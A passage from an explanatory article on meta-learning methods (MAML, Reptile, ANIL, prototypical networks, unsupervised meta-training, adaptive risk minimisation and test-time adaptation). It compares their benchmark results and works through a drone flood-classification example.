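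This argument is about what can be guaranteed. A single parameter has no features, but a real network does, and they may carry over to new conditions, as they did in most of Galan-Cuenca and colleagues' tests on unrelated datasets. The argument does settle a question that Dymond's first limit left open, by showing that a meta-trained model can do better or worse than a jointly trained one on a task far outside the training distribution, even when both adapt to the same labels.

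### First-order MAML and Reptile

First-order MAML omits the second derivative by replacing the bracket in the outer update with 1. It still adapts a copy and computes the gradient at the adapted parameters, but applies that gradient directly to the starting parameters.

Finn and colleagues compared full MAML with the first-order version on MiniImageNet, a set of small photographs from 100 classes often used for few-shot tests. In 5-way tests, full MAML reached 48.7% accuracy with one example per class and 63.1% with five. The first-order version reached 48.1% and 63.2%, differences well within the margin of error. Finn and colleagues suggested that the type of network they used is almost linear over short distances, which would make most second derivatives close to zero. The results come from a network with four convolutional layers, trained from scratch in 2017, so they are useful for comparing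 algorithms but are weak evidence of what current models can achieve.

Nichol and colleagues simplified the method further with Reptile. It takes several gradient steps on one task to reach adapted parameters θ′, then moves the starting point part of the way towards them:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon\,(\theta'-\theta)$$

Here ε sets how far to move. Reptile needs no second derivative and no split into support and query sets, which helps when each task has few examples. But with only one inner step it is the same as joint training, so the meta-learning comes entirely from the second and later steps.

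To find out why this works, Nichol and colleagues expanded the average outer update of each method for small step sizes. All three updates contain the same two parts. One moves the starting point towards the joint training solution. The other increases the agreement between gradients from different batches of the same task, so that a step on one batch also lowers the loss on the next. This second part is what helps a model generalise from a few examples. Its weight relative to the first part is 2α(k − 1) in MAML, α(k − 1) in first-order MAML and ½α(k − 1) in Reptile, where α is the step size and k is the number of batches used from each task.

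The two-task example shows the same order, although its steps are too large for the approximation to be exact. With k = 2, MAML and its first-order version each take one inner step, and Reptile takes two.

| Training method | Starting point | Summed loss before adaptation | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3 | 6 | 2.63 |
| Reptile, two inner steps | 2.73 | 6.15 | 2.24 |
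| First-order MAML | 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| MAML | 1 | 14 | 1.13 |

Initializations that perform better after adaptation perform worse before it. A team that isn't sure it will always get labels could therefore have a reason to prefer Reptile besides its needing less computation.

With more inner steps, Reptile's starting point in this example moves towards 2, the midpoint between the two optima. Nichol and colleagues argue informally that Reptile generally ends up near the solutions of all the training tasks, but they advise readers to take this argument much less seriously than the expansion. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes Reptile's theoretical foundation as somewhat weaker than MAML's, because Reptile doesn't directly optimise performance after adaptation, and says Reptile may be slightly less accurate in some settings.

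Recent applied work often accepts that trade-off. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025), which tries to identify people who secretly run several accounts, uses Reptile because it performs similarly to MAML and takes less compute to train. Myren and colleagues used only Reptile and first-order MAML for their earthquake signals, partly because second derivatives can make training unstable.

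### Adapting only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier, often called its head, turns the features from the earlier layers into a score for each class. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) proposed ANIL, short for "almost no inner loop", a version of MAML whose inner loop adapts only the head, both during meta-training and afterwards. The outer loop still trains the whole network.

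ANIL does about as well as MAML on the usual tests. In 5-way tests on MiniImageNet, ANIL reached 46.7% accuracy with one example per class and 61.5% with five, compared with 46.9% and 63.1% for MAML. In 20-way tests on Omniglot characters, ANIL's accuracy was 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher. It also adapted about four times as fast, since each inner step requires much less computation. ANIL's outer update still differentiates through the changes to the last layer, so it isn't a first-order method.

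### Prototypical networks

Prototypical networks, one of the three methods in the tests by Galan-Cuenca and colleagues, adapt without any gradient step. A neural network f converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. To adapt to new classes, the system averages the embeddings of each class's support examples, and the average is the prototype of that class. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, define the prototype of class k and the probability that a new image x belongs to it as

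$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f(x_i),\qquad p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\|f(x)-c_k\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|f(x)-c_j\|^2}}$$

where Sₖ is the set of support examples of class k. The closer an image lies to a prototype, the more probable that class becomes.

Meta-training repeatedly draws a set of classes, computes their prototypes from some of the examples, and adjusts the embedding function f so that the remaining examples land near the prototypes of their own classes. Snell and colleagues got better results when the training tasks had more classes than the test tasks. They also found it usually best to use the same number of examples per class in training and testing.

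With squared distance, the formula is equivalent to an ordinary linear last layer with weights 2cₖ and a constant term of −‖cₖ‖². A prototypical network therefore calculates its last layer directly from the support set, whereas ANIL trains its last layer by gradient steps. There is no step size or number of steps to choose, and the crew can add a class just by averaging its examples.

In 5-way tests on MiniImageNet, Snell and colleagues reported 49.4% accuracy with one example per class and 68.2% with five, compared with 48.7% and 63.1% for MAML. Some of the difference may come from their training tasks, which had 20 or 30 classes while MAML's had five. Finn and colleagues note that approaches based on comparing examples, like Snell and colleagues' method, are hard to extend beyond classification, for instance to reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by trial and error.

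Prototypical networks can become more confident as an image becomes less familiar, because their predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the image's squared distances to the prototypes. This is a weakness for graceful degradation, and accuracy doesn't measure it. Suppose the embedding is a single number, and the prototypes are 0 for "dry" and 2 for "flooded". A photograph at 0.5 has squared distances of 0.25 and 2.25, which gives an 88% probability of "dry". A photograph at −10 may show something else entirely, but its squared distances are 100 and 144, which gives a probability of "dry" above 99.99%. A simple precaution is to send a photograph to a person if it is farther from the nearest prototype than was normal on held-out tasks.

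### Rapid learning or reused features

There are two explanations of why MAML works. In the first, rapid learning, a few training steps from the starting point change the network's features substantially to suit the new task. In the second, feature reuse, the starting point already has suitable features and adaptation mostly changes the last layer. Which explanation is right affects how well MAML is likely to cope with a large shift, because reused features help only if they suit the new data.

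Raghu and colleagues found that MAML's adaptation relies mainly on reusing features already learned in training. They trained networks with MAML as usual, then let only the last layer change during adaptation. Accuracy on MiniImageNet fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's output before and after normal adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The earlier layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5.

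In another test, they removed the last layer and classified each image by its similarity to the support images. Accuracy was 48.0% with one example per class and 62.2% with five, about the same as with adaptation. How the features were learned mattered much more. In the same one-example test, features from ordinary classification training gave 39.7%, and features from an untrained network gave 32.9%. Other studies, cited by Collins and colleagues, found ordinary training as good as MAML in this respect, so the gap between the two may depend on the training details.

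The new classes in these experiments came from the same dataset as the training classes, so it isn't surprising that the old features still suited them. The tests also renumbered the classes in every task, which forces the last layer to change. A new kind of camera on a drone creates nearly the reverse situation, because "flooded" still has the same meaning but the early layers receive different images. Raghu and colleagues acknowledged that they mainly used standard benchmarks.

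Later work supports that caution. *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) argued that the result depends heavily on the dataset, and reported less feature reuse when only the benchmark changed. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, a variant that does the opposite of ANIL by adapting the earlier layers and leaving the last one fixed. BOIL did better than MAML and ANIL when the training and test data came from different datasets, which suggests that reusing features unchanged may not be the best strategy in that case.

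Feature reuse also can't be the whole explanation. The model in the two-task example has no features to reuse, yet MAML still lowers its loss after adaptation, solely through a better initialization.

The evidence favours ANIL or a prototypical network when the new site has new classes but its images resemble the training images. If the images will look different, the earlier layers probably have to adapt too. That means changing many more parameters with the same few labels, so a team should compare both options on held-out tasks from a different domain before choosing.

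### Adapting at a new site

At a new site, the crew labels some photographs, loads the stored parameters and runs the inner loop. The crew should start from these parameters even if it has a copy adapted to the previous site, because meta-training prepared only the stored ones for fast adaptation. The labelled photographs should resemble the support sets used in training. If those sets were random samples, the crew shouldn't label only the clearest photographs.

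Ten examples each of "flooded" and "dry" make 20 labels. Before meta-training, the team should estimate how many labels the crew will have time to make, and build support sets of that size. The size doesn't always have to match exactly, since the sine-wave network trained with ten points per task and also adapted well with five or 20.

For the step size and number of steps, the settings from meta-training are the natural place to start. Finn and colleagues used these:

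| Test | Labels for adaptation | Inner step size | Steps in meta-training | Steps in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way | 5 or 25 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Omniglot, 20-way | 20 or 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniImageNet, 5-way | 5 or 25 | 0.01 | 5 | 10 |

The step size varies by a factor of 40, so a value that suits one problem can't simply be copied to another. The number of steps is more flexible, and in two of the three rows it was higher in testing than in training.

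MAML can lose its advantage over joint training if the adaptation step is much smaller than the one used in meta-training. In the two-task example, MAML training with an inner step of 0.25 gave θ = 1. After a single step of 0.05, the summed loss would be 10.2 from θ = 1 but 5.1 from θ = 3, the jointly trained model.

A step can also be too large for an unfamiliar task. If the task were ten times as steep as the first training task, a step of 0.25 would overshoot and make the loss 2.25 times as large as before. Half that step would reduce the loss to a sixteenth of its original value. If the loss on the support set rises after the first step, the crew should go back to the stored parameters and try a smaller step. Finn and colleagues found that halving the step size after the first step worked better in their reinforcement learning tests.

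Deciding when to stop is harder. In ordinary training, developers hold back some examples as a validation set and stop when the error on them begins to rise. A crew with 20 labels can't spare many. If it held back ten photographs and the true accuracy was 80%, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 13 points, too large to tell whether five steps are better than eight.

Hoppmann and Scholz explain that few-shot tasks don't need their own validation sets, because developers can reserve whole tasks for validation during meta-training. The team can use those tasks to set the number of adaptation steps in advance. It adapts the model to each task with 20 labels, records the query error after every step for up to, say, 20 steps, and chooses the number that gives a low average error without very high errors on the worst tasks. The crew then uses that number at the new site. If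 the site differs a lot from the validation tasks, the number may be wrong, most likely too low if the labels are good.

Too many gradient steps are dangerous because the loss on the support set keeps falling even when the model is getting worse. Suppose the best value at a new site is θ = 2, but a few unrepresentative labels make it look like 6. The true loss is ½(θ − 2)², and the model is trained on the label loss ½(θ − 6)², starting from θ = 1 with a step size of 0.25. The true loss falls from 0.5 to 0.03 after one step, but rises to 0.71 after two, which is worse than not adapting at all. It reaches 1.79 after three steps and eventually approaches 8, while the loss on the labels falls steadily from 12.5 towards zero.

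Cross-validation gives the crew a rough check that uses every label. They split the 20 photographs into five groups of four, adapt from the stored parameters five times, leaving out a different group each time, and score each adapted model on the group left out. The combined accuracy still has a standard error of around 9 points, but the check can detect a serious failure. If this accuracy falls with more steps while the support loss keeps improving, the model is overfitting.

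Unlabelled photographs can also help check the adaptation. Two models adapted to different halves of the labels should agree on most new images, and their confidence shouldn't jump to nearly 100% everywhere. In the tests by Raghu and colleagues, the parameters changed very little during adaptation in every layer except the last. If the early layers change much more at a new site than they did on the validation tasks, either the model is fitting chance patterns in the labels or the old features don't suit the new images. Restricting adaptation to the last layer helps only in the first case, and the crew will usually need more labels to tell which case applies.

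## Meta-training without labels

The usual few-shot image tests renumber the classes in every task, so meta-training uses the labels only to tell which images belong together. An automatic rule that groups images sensibly could replace the labels. Researchers have mostly tried treating clusters of similar images as classes, or treating each image as its own class with altered copies as further examples.

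Meta-training without labels can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Khodadadeh, Bölöni and Shah (2018) count 24,005 labels for MAML in the 5-way 1-shot test on Omniglot, one for each of 20 drawings of 1,200 training characters and one for each of the five classes in the new task. Their method needs only the five labels for the new task.

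### Clusters as classes

*Unsupervised Learning via Meta-Learning* (Hsu, Levine and Finn, 2018) describes a clustering method called CACTUs. It starts with a network, such as an autoencoder, that has learned to turn images into embeddings without labels. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters, which Hsu and colleagues set to 500. On MiniImageNet they repeated the clustering 50 times, randomly rescaling the embedding each time so that each run grouped the images differently.

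One 5-way 1-shot task then comes together like this:

1. Pick one of the 50 groupings at random.
2. Pick five of its 500 clusters, say numbers 12, 88, 203, 341 and 477.
3. Draw six images from each cluster, 30 in all.
4. Number the five clusters from 1 to 5 in random order.
5. Put one image from each cluster in the support set and the other five in the query set.

MAML or a prototypical network trains on these images just as it would on a labelled task.

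The clusters often differ from the classes a person would choose. Some of the clusters Hsu and colleagues show match real classes, but one contains white hats, another groups images by their artefacts, and others make no sense. Clusters can also split a real class. MiniImageNet has 64 training classes, so 500 clusters means about eight per class. Even if each cluster contained only one class and all classes were split evenly, about 13% of 5-way tasks would contain two clusters from the same class, and the model would have to learn to separate images of that class from each other.

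Hsu and colleagues concluded that meta-training on bad enough groups of images is worse than no meta-training. In the 5-way 1-shot test on Omniglot, a network trained from scratch on the five labelled images reached 52.5% accuracy. Meta-training on random groups lowered this to 26.0%, and groups made by clustering the raw pixels gave 30.6%. With clusters from a good embedding, accuracy rose to 68.8%.

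Part of that gain comes from the embedding, since a linear classifier on the same embedding reached 61.1% without meta-training. Meta-training added about eight points. It added more on MiniImageNet, raising accuracy from 29.4% to 39.9%.

### Altered copies as classes

Khodadadeh and colleagues' method, UMTRA, needs no clustering. For a 5-way 1-shot task, it draws five unlabelled images at random and numbers them 1 to 5 to form the support set. It then makes an altered copy of each image, with the same number, to form the query set. On Omniglot, the alterations blank out random pixels and shift the character by up to six pixels.

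A false class arises when two of the five images show the same thing. If the collection has c classes with m images each, the probability that N random images all come from different classes is

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{(c-i)\,m}{cm-i}$$

The probability that the images sampled for a 5-way task all come from different classes is 99.21% on Omniglot and 85.23% on MiniImageNet, which has far fewer classes. About one in seven MiniImageNet tasks therefore trains the model to separate images of the same class.

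The disaster drone would do much worse. If half of its photographs show flooded ground and half show dry ground, two random photographs belong to the same class half the time. Unequal class sizes cause the same problem. If 60% of the photographs in a collection show ordinary rooftops, about 91% of 5-way tasks would contain at least two photographs of rooftops. UMTRA therefore suits collections with many kinds of object, none of them very common.

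The alterations matter just as much. With exact copies as queries, accuracy on Omniglot was 52.9%, about the same as without meta-training, because the outer loop scored the model on the same images it had adapted to. Blanking out pixels raised accuracy to 67.0%, and adding shifts of up to six pixels raised it to 83.8%. Accuracy was only 77% with shifts of 9 to 12 pixels, so a copy can also differ too much from the original.

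The model also learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. If the copies vary in colour, it learns to ignore colour, even though brown water may be the clearest sign of a flood.

Choosing good alterations can depend on labelled data. On MiniImageNet, the best hand-picked set gave 35.1% accuracy. Khodadadeh and colleagues reached 39.9% with AutoAugment, a set of alterations that an earlier algorithm had learned from labelled images. Antoniou and Storkey (2019), in *Assume, Augment and Learn*, objected that this in a way "defeats the purpose of unsupervised learning". Even with hand-picked alterations, a team needs some labelled tasks to find out which set works.

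Khodadadeh and colleagues tested whether altered copies helped simply by enlarging the new task's small support set. They trained a network from scratch on the five labelled Omniglot images and altered copies of them. The network reached only 55.8% accuracy, so most of the improvement to 83.8% came from meta-training.

UMTRA always meta-trains with one example per class. When it was then adapted with five or 20 labels per class on MiniImageNet, accuracy dipped after the first step and took several more to recover, so a crew with ten labels per class would have to continue adapting past that dip.

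### Comparing methods at equal labelling effort

Several studies have found that an ordinary classifier, trained on all classes at once, does as well as meta-learning in few-shot tests. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, argue that this comparison is unfair because ordinary training uses more labelling effort. Choosing the right one of 64 classes takes 2.6 times as much information as choosing one of five (log 64 divided by log 5). They propose giving both methods the same total amount of information, H. For m images in C equally common classes, the expected number of correct labels is then

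$$m'=\frac{m}{C}\,e^{H/m}$$

The labels are random guesses when H is zero, with one in C correct, and are all correct when H is m log C. A budget of m log 5 is enough to label 5-way tasks perfectly, but if the labeller has to choose among 64 classes, only five labels in 64 will be correct.

The formula leads to a condition under which theory favours meta-learning. Let C₁ be the number of classes in the whole dataset, C₂ the number in each task, and k the number of examples per class in a task, counting both support and query examples. Ordinary training then has m e^{H/m}/C₁ correctly labelled images. Meta-learning needs kC₂ correctly labelled images for each task, so if no two tasks share an image, it has m e^{H/m}/(kC₂²) correct tasks. The theoretical limit on the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks as these numbers grow. It is therefore tighter for meta-learning when

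$$C_2^2\,k<C_1$$

For 5-way 1-shot tasks with one query per class, k is 2 and the left side is 50. Omniglot, with more than 1,600 classes, meets the condition easily. MiniImageNet's 64 training classes barely meet it, and a second query per class would violate it. A drone that only distinguishes flooded from dry can't meet it, since C₁ and C₂ are both 2.

Ordinary training isn't necessarily better when the condition fails, because the theory compares only upper limits on the error. Real tasks can also share images, which gives meta-learning more tasks than the formula allows.

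The account of labelling effort is harder to accept. Someone who recognises a robin doesn't need 2.6 times as long to pick its name from a list of 64 as from a list of five. A team with a small budget would label some of the images correctly rather than all of them badly. In standard meta-training, the tasks come from a dataset that people have already fully labelled, so meta-learning saves no labelling effort. The argument is more convincing for automatic labels such as clusters, which take little effort to produce but are often wrong.

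For such labels, robustness to errors matters most. Guan and colleagues tested it by corrupting some of the training labels. The table gives accuracy in 5-way 1-shot tests.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 0% | 94.51% | 94.46% |
| Omniglot | 15% | 82.44% | 91.58% |
| Omniglot | 30% | 64.65% | 80.72% |
| MiniImageNet | 0% | 47.04% | 46.81% |
| MiniImageNet | 30% | 29.68% | 37.51% |

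The methods tie when the labels are correct, but when 30% are wrong, MAML leads by 16 points on Omniglot and 8 on MiniImageNet. This test equalises the share of wrong labels, not the labelling effort. When Guan and colleagues equalised effort on two collections of 3D objects, MAML led by only 2.4 to 4.4 points.

They also tracked how much each layer changed during training. Wrong labels disturbed every layer of the ordinary classifier, but mainly the last layer of the meta-trained networks. The last layer adapts anew to each task, so it can probably absorb many of that task's label errors before they affect the shared features.

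### MINO and the earlier methods

Guan and colleagues built a label-free method, MINO, around this result. It also uses clusters, but finds them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. The number of classes therefore varies from task to task, and the last layer adjusts to match. MINO drops very small clusters. In the outer loop, it gives less weight to tasks for which the model's internal representation of the images is unstable, because instability suggests wrong labels.

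The next table shows their accuracy figures for several methods. PsCo is a method from 2023 that learns by contrasting images with each other.

| Method | Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUs with MAML | 67.98% | 47.48% | 39.11% | 53.40% |
| UMTRA | 82.97% | 73.51% | 39.14% | 49.21% |
| PsCo | 93.25% | 82.06% | 42.90% | 54.87% |
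| MINO | 93.75% | 83.57% | 44.73% | 60.38% |
| MAML with labels | 94.46% | 84.60% | 46.81% | 62.13% |

MINO comes within about two points of labelled MAML in all four tests, where UMTRA trailed MAML by 7 to 13 points. However, most of the progress on Omniglot came before MINO, and the labelled baseline is still the small network from 2017.

It is less clear which part of MINO accounts for its performance. Guan and colleagues removed its parts one at a time, and accuracy in the 5-way 1-shot test on Omniglot fell to 74.3% when they replaced meta-learning with ordinary training. But the Omniglot figures they give for the complete method in that comparison are identical to those of a rival method in their main results, which looks like a copying error. The drop is about 19 points whether it is measured from that figure or from MINO's figure in the main results, so meta-learning seems to matter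 here.

Adapting only the last layer worked well in Raghu and colleagues' tests with labelled tasks, but was less successful with MINO. On Omniglot, this version reached 90% slightly sooner than the version that adapts every layer, after 13,987 seconds of training instead of 14,723. However, it never reached 93.5%, which the version that adapts every layer reached after about seven hours.

### Unlabelled images from another domain

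CACTUs and UMTRA both assume that the unlabelled images come from the same distribution as the new task. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues dropped this assumption in the label-free half of their study. Their altered-copy method uses the original image as the query, the reverse of UMTRA's arrangement. Their clustering method sets a minimum cluster size so that every cluster has enough images for a task.

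The table gives the average gain in accuracy over no pre-training, in percentage points.

| Pre-training on another dataset | Before fine-tuning on the support set | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 20.35 | 27.97 |
| Altered copies, no labels | 19.78 | 27.71 |
| Clusters, no labels | 16.51 | 24.98 |

The often-quoted figures of 27.71 and 27.97 thus come from networks also trained on the new task's labels. The study's headline gain of 23.75 points for labelled out-of-domain data was measured before fine-tuning, so comparing it with 27.71 would make the label-free method look better than using labels.

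Clustering worked best with 1,000 clusters, the largest number tested. In the 10-shot tests, a poor choice of number lowered scores by up to 18.34 points without fine-tuning but only 1.84 with it, so a few good labels at the new site can offset much of the loss from bad clusters.

Without labels, altered copies scored only 0.26 points lower after fine-tuning, whereas UMTRA scored about 11 points lower on Omniglot. The networks and tests differ, but a likely reason for the gap is how well the source data match the target. Labels for other handwritten characters help a model learn which differences between characters matter. Labels for medical scans are little help with that, so removing them makes little difference. Hsu and colleagues had suggested that label-free tasks might even beat labelled ones when the labelled tasks suit the target badly, but left this for others to test.

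More recent work applies the same idea to in-context learners, which are transformers that take labelled support images together with a query and predict the query's class without changing any parameters. Vettoruzzo, Vanschoren and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning via In-Context Learning*, trained one on tasks made by altering and mixing unlabelled images. It did better than earlier label-free methods and came close to some that use labels.

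*Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) then compared sources of unlabelled images for training such a model. Training on Meta-Album, a collection of small datasets from many domains, gave better results than training on ImageNet-1k, a single large dataset. The test images came from a Meta-Album domain left out of training. Variety seems to have mattered more than size, although the other Meta-Album datasets may also have resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet did.

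### Does it still take large amounts of data?

Dymond claims that unsupervised meta-learning reduces the need for labels but not for data. The claim is right about labels, but there is less evidence on data volume. Hsu and colleagues and Khodadadeh and colleagues removed the labels from labelled benchmarks, so their methods used as many images as labelled meta-training. UMTRA, for example, used 24,000 images on Omniglot and 38,400 on MiniImageNet. Neither group's main comparisons tested whether fewer images would be enough.

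These numbers are also small for a system with a camera. A drone that takes one photograph per second collects 24,000 in under seven hours. But successive photographs show nearly the same scene, so UMTRA could treat two photographs of the same roof as different classes.

The images must also suit the target. If an archive contains no images of snow, removing the need for labels won't add any. But if it contains some that nobody noticed, label-free training can use them, whereas a team labeling by hand would first have to think of snow as a condition worth covering. This slightly weakens Dymond's other limit, that meta-learning works only for known unknowns, because someone must have recorded the condition but nobody needs to have foreseen it.

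Labels, the number of images and their match to the target therefore need separate planning. Meta-training can work without labels, apart from a small labelled set for choosing alterations or cluster settings. The main benchmarks still use tens of thousands of images, and no one has established the minimum. The match to the target is the hardest requirement to meet, because it depends on what data already exist.

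### Labels at the new site

Almost all the accuracies above come from models that received labelled examples of the new task, so the drone crew would still have to label its 20 photographs on arrival.

Guan and colleagues tested MINO without labels for adaptation. On DomainNet, a collection of images in six visual styles, they trained on five styles and tested on the sixth. MINO reached 22.7% accuracy across 345 classes, which is far above chance but too low for most uses. Even a much better model of this kind could only sort the drone's photographs into two groups, and someone would have to identify which group is "flooded".

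## Adapting when the new data have no labels

Often nobody can label examples from the new conditions in time. A drone may have to report floods on its first flight, and in other applications the correct answers arrive weeks late or never. Zhang (2020), in *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift*, gives the example of handwriting transcription software, where asking every new user to correct the output would be cumbersome and might put people off.

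Without labels, the model can adapt using only the inputs. These can still be informative because they usually arrive in groups. For example, a user writes whole sentences, and a drone takes hundreds of photographs of one site.

### Adaptive risk minimization

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, proposed meta-training a model to use such unlabelled batches. Their method, ARM, requires labelled training data that divide into groups, such as one group per writer or per past disaster. A round of training has four steps:

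1. Pick a training group at random and draw a batch of labelled examples from it.
2. Set the labels aside and adapt the model using the inputs alone.
3. Predict the labels of the same examples with the adapted model, and compare the predictions with the true labels.
4. Update the starting parameters and the adaptation procedure in the direction that would have reduced the errors.

At a new site, the system runs the second step on the new photographs and then makes its predictions. The objective is

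$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid z}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\bigl(g(x_k;\theta'),\,y_k\bigr)\right],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi)$$

where z is the group, K the batch size (50 in the experiments), g the prediction model with parameters θ, and h the adaptation procedure with parameters φ. The labels y enter the loss ℓ but not h. ARM can therefore adapt and score on the same examples, without a separate query set.

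Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a handwritten character that could be an "a" or a "2" with a loop. An ordinary model classified it as "2". The ARM model did too when it had only two unlabelled characters from the same writer, but with a batch of 50, which included other "2"s and "a"s, it correctly switched to "a". They explain that a writer whose other "2"s have no loops probably meant an "a". No fixed model can classify such a character correctly for every writer, because the same shape can be a "2" from one writer and an "a" from another.

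If every training group contained only one label, the model could learn to identify that label from the batch and give it to every image in it. A drone team should therefore avoid training batches that show only flooded ground.

### Three ways to use a batch

Zhang and colleagues tested three adaptation procedures:

- ARM-CML uses a second network to turn each input into a list of numbers. The average of these lists, called the context, becomes an extra input to the prediction model.
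- ARM-BN uses batch normalization layers, which rescale each internal feature by its mean and spread. An ordinary model applies averages stored during training, while ARM-BN recalculates them from the new batch.
- ARM-LL takes a gradient step as MAML does, but on a loss computed by another network from the model's outputs, without labels. The outer loop trains this loss network too.

They ran four image classification tests. The first used digits rotated by 0 to 130 degrees, with few training examples of the largest rotations. The second used handwritten characters in 62 classes, from 262 writers in training and 35 others in testing. The last two used corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with 56 corruptions in training and 22 others, mostly of different types, in testing.

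The table gives accuracy on the worst group, then average accuracy across groups. Test-time training, one of the baselines, adapts each model by having it predict how far an image has been rotated.

| Method | Rotated digits | New writers | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.3 / 93.6 | 62.9 / 80.1 | 49.6 / 69.8 | 19.3 / 41.4 |
| New batch statistics only | 75.1 / 93.9 | 66.9 / 81.1 | 62.5 / 79.4 | 23.9 / 42.8 |
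| Test-time training | 81.1 / 95.4 | 64.1 / 83.4 | 66.6 / 75.6 | 19.7 / 41.4 |
| ARM-CML | 88.7 / 96.7 | 67.8 / 85.7 | 67.7 / 79.2 | 21.4 / 43.3 |
| ARM-BN | 82.8 / 95.3 | 72.6 / 85.7 | 71.1 / 80.9 | 27.7 / 44.9 |
| ARM-LL | 87.2 / 96.3 | 69.6 / 85.6 | 66.9 / 75.7 | 27.1 / 44.2 |

Other baselines used the groups in training but did not adapt afterwards. The best of them reached 82.8 / 95.6 on the digits and 66.5 / 82.3 on the new writers. On CIFAR-10-C, three such methods had worst-group accuracies of 42% to 45%, lower than that of ordinary training.

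The abstract reports gains of 1–4% in test accuracy. The fairest check compares ARM-BN with using new batch statistics without meta-training, since both adapt in the same way and differ only in whether each training batch came from a single group. In this comparison, meta-training added 1.4 to 4.6 points to average accuracy and 3.8 to 8.6 points on the worst group. The other two variants were less consistent, and both had lower average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C than new batch statistics alone.

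When Zhang and colleagues drew ARM-CML's training batches from all groups at once instead of from one group at a time, its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C dropped from 79.2% to 68.2%. A team with no record of which group each example belongs to can try to infer the groups. On the rotated digits, ARM-CML with inferred groups reached 81.7% accuracy on the worst rotation, compared with 88.7% with the true groups and 74.3% for ordinary training.

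ARM-CML and ARM-BN can adapt without receiving the whole batch at once, because they can update their averages after each input. They came close to full accuracy after 10 rotated digits or 25 Tiny ImageNet images.

### What the inputs must reveal

ARM assumes that the inputs carry information about how the labels depend on them. In handwriting recognition, for example, a writer's other characters show how that person forms an "a". Zhang and colleagues note that adaptation would not help if the distribution of inputs were independent of the rule linking inputs to labels.

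Unlabelled data can also support two opposite conclusions. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) analyses a rule that moves a decision threshold to the average score of the new batch. For example, a drone's model might give each photograph a flood score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, around a mean of −1 for dry photographs and +1 for flooded ones. The two kinds are equally common in training, so the threshold is 0. At a new site, the average score is 0.8.

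| Cause of the higher average | Error with threshold at 0 | Error with threshold at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A new camera adds 0.8 to every score | 17% | 2% |
| 90% of the photographs show floods | 2% | 31% |

The average is the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the average can't determine whether to move the threshold. A histogram of the scores would help, because it has two equal peaks in the first case and one large and one small peak in the second. The features of the data that a method uses therefore determine what it can safely do. The method only has to identify which action gives the lower error, not the whole cause of the shift.

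Sometimes even the full set of inputs is misleading. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe a model that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site's training notes were chosen in a way that made such mentions unusually common, but after deployment the site sends its ordinary notes. If the model recognises the site by its writing style and applies the old rate, it will overestimate substance abuse there. Adapting to the style would strengthen its mistaken link between the site and substance abuse. Such cases require at least a few labels.

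### Test-time training and entropy minimisation

Other methods adapt to unlabelled inputs without meta-training. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced test-time training, which gives the network a second task whose labels can be generated automatically. The network predicts whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The main task and the rotation task share the early layers, and training minimises the sum of their losses.

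For each new image, the standard version updates the shared layers with ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, predicts the class and then discards the updates. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the updates, so it can accumulate information about a lasting shift.

This improves classification only if learning to predict rotation also helps to recognise the object. For a small step of size η,

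$$L_{\text{class}}(\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{rot}})\approx L_{\text{class}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{class}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{rot}}$$

so the classification loss falls when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Over 75 sets of corrupted images, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between this agreement and the improvement from the standard version. A crew can't calculate the agreement at a new site, because the classification gradient requires labels.

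In a test on video frames, the standard version raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% but left aeroplanes at 70.2%. Black margins on many aeroplane images revealed the rotation, and an aeroplane in an empty sky often has no obvious upright position. Photographs taken straight down from a drone also lack an obvious upright position, so a drone team would need a different second training task.

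Entropy minimisation needs no second job and no change to the original training. The entropy of a prediction,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where p_c is the probability given to class c, is high when the model is unsure and zero when one class has all the probability. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, recalculated the batch normalization statistics on the new data, as ARM-BN does. They then took gradient steps to lower the average entropy, changing only the scale and offset of each normalised feature, which make up less than 1% of the parameters.

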